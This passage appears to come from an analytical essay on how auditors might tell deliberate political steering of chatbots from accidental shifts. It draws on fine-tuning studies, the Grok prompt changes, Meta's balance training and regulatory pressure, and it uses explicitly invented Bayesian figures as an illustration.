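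The effect varied by economic topic. Adding the study's general effect to its figure for each topic gives −0.23 for labour unions, −0.01 for the minimum wage and +0.03 for taxation, where a negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. If the hypothetical model had turned against minimum wages, truthfulness training would therefore be a poor explanation. Ordinary preference data would be a poor explanation too, because reward models trained on it favoured the left-leaning side of that question.

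These were small models by current standards. Hagendorff (2025) argues much more broadly in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because avoiding harm, treating groups fairly and accepting scientific consensus are closer to progressive principles. His argument is more convincing on climate change than on the minimum wage, where both sides say they are preventing harm (lost jobs or low pay) and economists dispute the evidence. Lee and colleagues' later tests also count against it, because the most accurate models showed almost no gap in favour of intervention.

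Legal compliance is a different kind of innocent explanation, because the developer changes the answers on purpose to obey the law. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites Colorado's AI law as a reason a company might steer its model. An auditor can check this explanation fairly easily, since laws are public.

A general upgrade can change a model's political answers unpredictably. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on tasks such as classification and summarisation significantly affected models' scores on political quizzes. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, using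 about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both shifted similarly, towards gun rights and abortion rights. Part of this may be noise, because the training made the models less coherent. But a change with no consistent political direction looks more like a side effect than steering.

### When only one topic changes

If only the answers about the minimum wage changed, a general upgrade seems unlikely to be the cause. The strength of this evidence depends on how often accidental changes affect only one subject.

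Experiments suggest that the political effects of training a model on one topic often spread to others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions. The answers were dry and defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. Right-leaning answers also moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved the model left 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. Even economics answers written to be balanced moved the model to the right. A developer could easily tilt a model with material that nobody at the company regarded as political.

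Deliberate fine-tuning spreads in the same way, so a narrow change may be better evidence of how it was made than of why. When Graham and colleagues put five of the right-leaning examples in a prompt, without any training, the economics answers moved most of the way but answers on other subjects moved far less. A change in the minimum-wage answers alone therefore seems more likely to come from a prompt than from training. A prompt is also more likely to be deliberate, because somebody has to write it. But the effects of prompts aren't always narrow, since those that Bućan and colleagues tested also affected subjects the prompts didn't mention.

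Training can produce narrow changes too. When Graham and colleagues mixed the right-leaning economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary training data, only two of ten other subjects still showed a significant shift. Real post-training uses a far larger share of ordinary data. A developer could also confine the effect on purpose. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Wu (2025) greatly reduced the spread to other topics by inhibiting 5% of a model's neurons during fine-tuning.

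*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) presents a more awkward case. Models judged whether social media posts were true, and only the poster's job was changed. Post-training with an open recipe called Tülu 3 made models slightly more likely to doubt a line cook than an executive, but Meta's own post-training of the same Llama base model did not. The effect was under one percentage point, though in one of the models it reappeared on new sets of claims. Post-training barely changed how the models treated posters of different national origins.

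Nothing in the paper suggests that anybody wanted this result. An accidental change can therefore be narrow and specific to one developer's training, a pattern that would look suspicious in a comparison with competitors.

### Evidence that favours intent

A written instruction is usually the strongest evidence an outsider can get. The outsider still has to confirm that the text is genuine, that the company was using it, and that someone with authority approved it. If an employee added the "white genocide" text to Grok's prompt without permission, as xAI said, the text proves that the employee intended the change, but not that the company did.

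Timing can also help show that a change was deliberate, especially when an owner complains about a particular answer and it changes the next day. Timing is weaker evidence when the owner complains often, because more accidental changes will follow a complaint by chance. If an owner criticises the chatbot in one week out of ten, about one accidental change in ten will follow a complaint within a week, compared with about half if the owner criticises it every other week.

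If a model's answers shift in favour of its developer's interests, that is a reason to suspect a motive. The New Republic (2026) cites a PolitiFact list of changes to Grok that includes an instruction not to name Elon Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. In that case, the written instruction and the benefit to Grok's owner both suggest a deliberate change. The benefit alone is weaker evidence. Grok 4, for example, searched for Musk's opinions even though its prompt didn't tell it to.

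Internal documents and staff testimony are the most direct evidence of purpose. A message such as "make it less keen on wage floors" would leave little doubt about what its writer wanted. But one manager's message may not reflect what the company went on to do, and a former employee may have a grievance. Outsiders usually see such material only after a leak, a lawsuit or an official investigation.

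A company's intention may also be easier to see in other features of its product than in the political slant of its answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning and often barely relevant to the question, yet its answers scored left of centre on both quizzes in the tests. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have missed the choice of sources, which was the most suspicious feature.

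### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule also gives a way to combine these clues. The auditor multiplies the starting odds of steering by each clue's likelihood ratio (how many times more likely it is under steering than under an accident). The figures here are invented:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | 10% |
| Only the minimum-wage answers changed | 3 | 0.33 | 25% |
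| They changed just after the owner complained about them | 4 | 1.33 | 57% |
| The prompt contained an instruction about wage floors | 20 | 26.7 | 96% |

The topic and the timing together make steering slightly more likely than not, which is enough to justify investigating further but not to make an accusation. The written instruction is the strongest evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 20 rather than 1,000 because the text might be fake, out of date or the work of one employee.

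The result also depends on the starting odds. If the auditor had started at 1 to 99, the first two clues would raise the probability to only 11%, and all three would raise it to 71%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, both among steered changes and among accidental ones. Suppose 60% of steered changes affect a single topic and 40% follow a complaint, while for accidental changes the figures are 20% and 10%. If the clues are independent, the combined ratio is:

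(0.60 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.02 = 12

But one event can cause both clues. A widely reported study of minimum wages might change the pages that the model finds when it searches, and so its answers on that topic. The same study might provoke the owner into complaining. If 30% of single-topic accidents follow a complaint for reasons like this, the ratio falls to:

0.24 / (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.24 / 0.06 = 4

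The probability after two clues is then 31% instead of 57%. The written instruction raises it to 90% instead of 96%, assuming the instruction is independent of the other two clues.

An auditor can create the same problem by starting from the owner's complaints and then looking for matching changes, because this search favors changes whose timing fits. Auditors also have no collection of confirmed accidents and confirmed steering from which to estimate the ratios, so they should publish the result for several plausible values instead of a single percentage.

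### Applying the scheme to Grok

Grok's history contains nearly every kind of clue to whether a change was deliberate. Musk complained in public and promised fixes, xAI published instructions telling Grok to distrust the media, and the New York Times's re-runs showed that the prompts changed its answers. The published instructions show that xAI deliberately changed how Grok treats the media, so no calculation is needed on that point.

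It is harder to tell whether the developer meant to change the economic answers. They also moved to the right, but neither the known instructions nor the complaints behind the best-documented changes were about the economy. An instruction about the media is weaker evidence of an intention to change economic answers than an instruction about wages would be. If the media instruction has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the timing has one of 2, starting odds of 1 to 9 that the change was deliberate become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. These figures are only judgments, but they illustrate how evidence of deliberate change on one subject can be much less convincing when applied to another.

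If xAI found out that an instruction about the media had moved its model's answers on taxes, and kept the instruction anyway, the side effect would be harder to call accidental. Internal test results could show when xAI found out.

Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since Rozado's earlier tests, though a Pew Research Center quiz still placed it among "establishment liberals". Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of the shift, but the Times's re-runs show that prompts alone could have produced at least part of it. The Pew result is weak evidence against deliberate steering, because a developer can move a model to the right and still leave it left of center.

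### When a company openly trains for balance

Meta announced that it meant to change Llama's answers, so outsiders don't have to infer its intent. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, the company said that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted to remove bias so that Llama could articulate both sides. If training towards this goal moved Llama's answers on contested questions towards a midpoint that Meta had chosen, it was developer steering in the sense used here. The same applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have announced similar goals. The dispute is about the direction of the change, what the company disclosed, and whether it had good reason to make the change.

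According to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), experts saw Meta's effort more as catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI than as pursuing neutrality. 404 Media objected that Meta worried about a left-leaning bias while a large body of research had found AI systems discriminating by race, gender and nationality. Meta said the new model's lean was comparable to Grok's, which The New Republic took as a sign of surrender. But most measurements do show a left lean, and a company that finds one in its own product has a reasonable case for correcting it.

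Training for balance should reduce leans on both sides, and outsiders can test whether it does. Judging by Aldahoul and colleagues' survey, balanced training would move most models' spending answers to the right but Grok 4's tax answers to the left. "Balance" is a poor description of training that corrects only the left-leaning answers. The hypothetical developer could likewise claim balance while adding warnings about job losses to answers that favour a higher minimum wage but no warnings about low pay to answers that oppose one.

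Disclosure makes such training easier to defend. The FTC's proposal says that a company may be able to avoid deceiving consumers if it describes its model's aims truthfully. But Meta disclosed little. It blamed the lean on the text available on the internet and, as Gizmodo pointed out, had not disclosed the data it trained Llama on. A user who knows that a company aims for balance still doesn't know how the company changed the model's answers on wages.

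Whether balance is the right goal is a question of values. Hagendorff thinks that treating a left lean as a defect gives weight to harmful or false positions, and that real neutrality would mean indifference to harm. Rozado wants models to be accurate about facts and to avoid taking sides on lawful value questions that divide the public. On the minimum wage, Rozado's standard seems easier to apply, at least for a user who asks for information. A model can report the conflicting estimates and leave the user to weigh jobs against pay. The developer still can't avoid shaping the answer, because it has to decide which studies to mention and in what order.

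### Political pressure on developers

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, three chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey considered this factually wrong, given Trump's pro-Israel record, and argued that companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer-protection law if they advertise neutral products while training them to distort facts. He demanded that the four companies explain whether their algorithms treat political viewpoints differently and hand over all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs.

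There is a serious argument for this kind of pressure. Millions of people rely on chatbots, only the companies know how they trained them, and an attorney general can demand records that a university can't. Rozado, who doesn't assume that the models' leftward lean is deliberate, also thinks regulators should hold companies to their claims of impartiality. Even a New Republic article that strongly opposes the campaign concedes that the models lean left by the available measures.

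But Bailey's evidence was weak. A single ranking question with no agreed answer can't establish a lean. Three competitors' chatbots also gave the same answer, which makes a shared cause, such as training text, more likely than separate decisions to steer. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* adds that the letters were at odds with a congressional inquiry by Jim Jordan, a Republican. Jordan was pursuing technology companies for suppressing right-wing views, while Bailey in effect complained that they hadn't censored their chatbots enough.

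The larger objection is to governments deciding which answers are neutral. The FTC's proposal would treat some steering towards undisclosed "ideological objectives" as deceptive. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that this could include training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The New Republic notes that xAI, the company with the best-documented record of steering, appears in the proposal only in a footnote quoting its advertising. It also cites a warning from the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, that companies will over-comply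 because they can't tell what the standard requires.

In late 2025, Brookings tested five mainstream chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. The others, including Meta's Llama, still leaned left when they answered. The quizzes were short, so they could have missed a change limited to wages or taxes. Brookings also ran them months before the FTC made its proposal.

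Pressure from officials makes the timing of a change harder to interpret. If a model's answers on wages moved to the right soon after an official's letter, the developer might have changed them deliberately, but to avoid a lawsuit rather than to persuade users to oppose minimum wages. Officials also tend to write to all the leading companies at once. If all the companies complied, their models would shift together, and outsiders could detect the change only by comparing new answers with ones saved before the letters went out.
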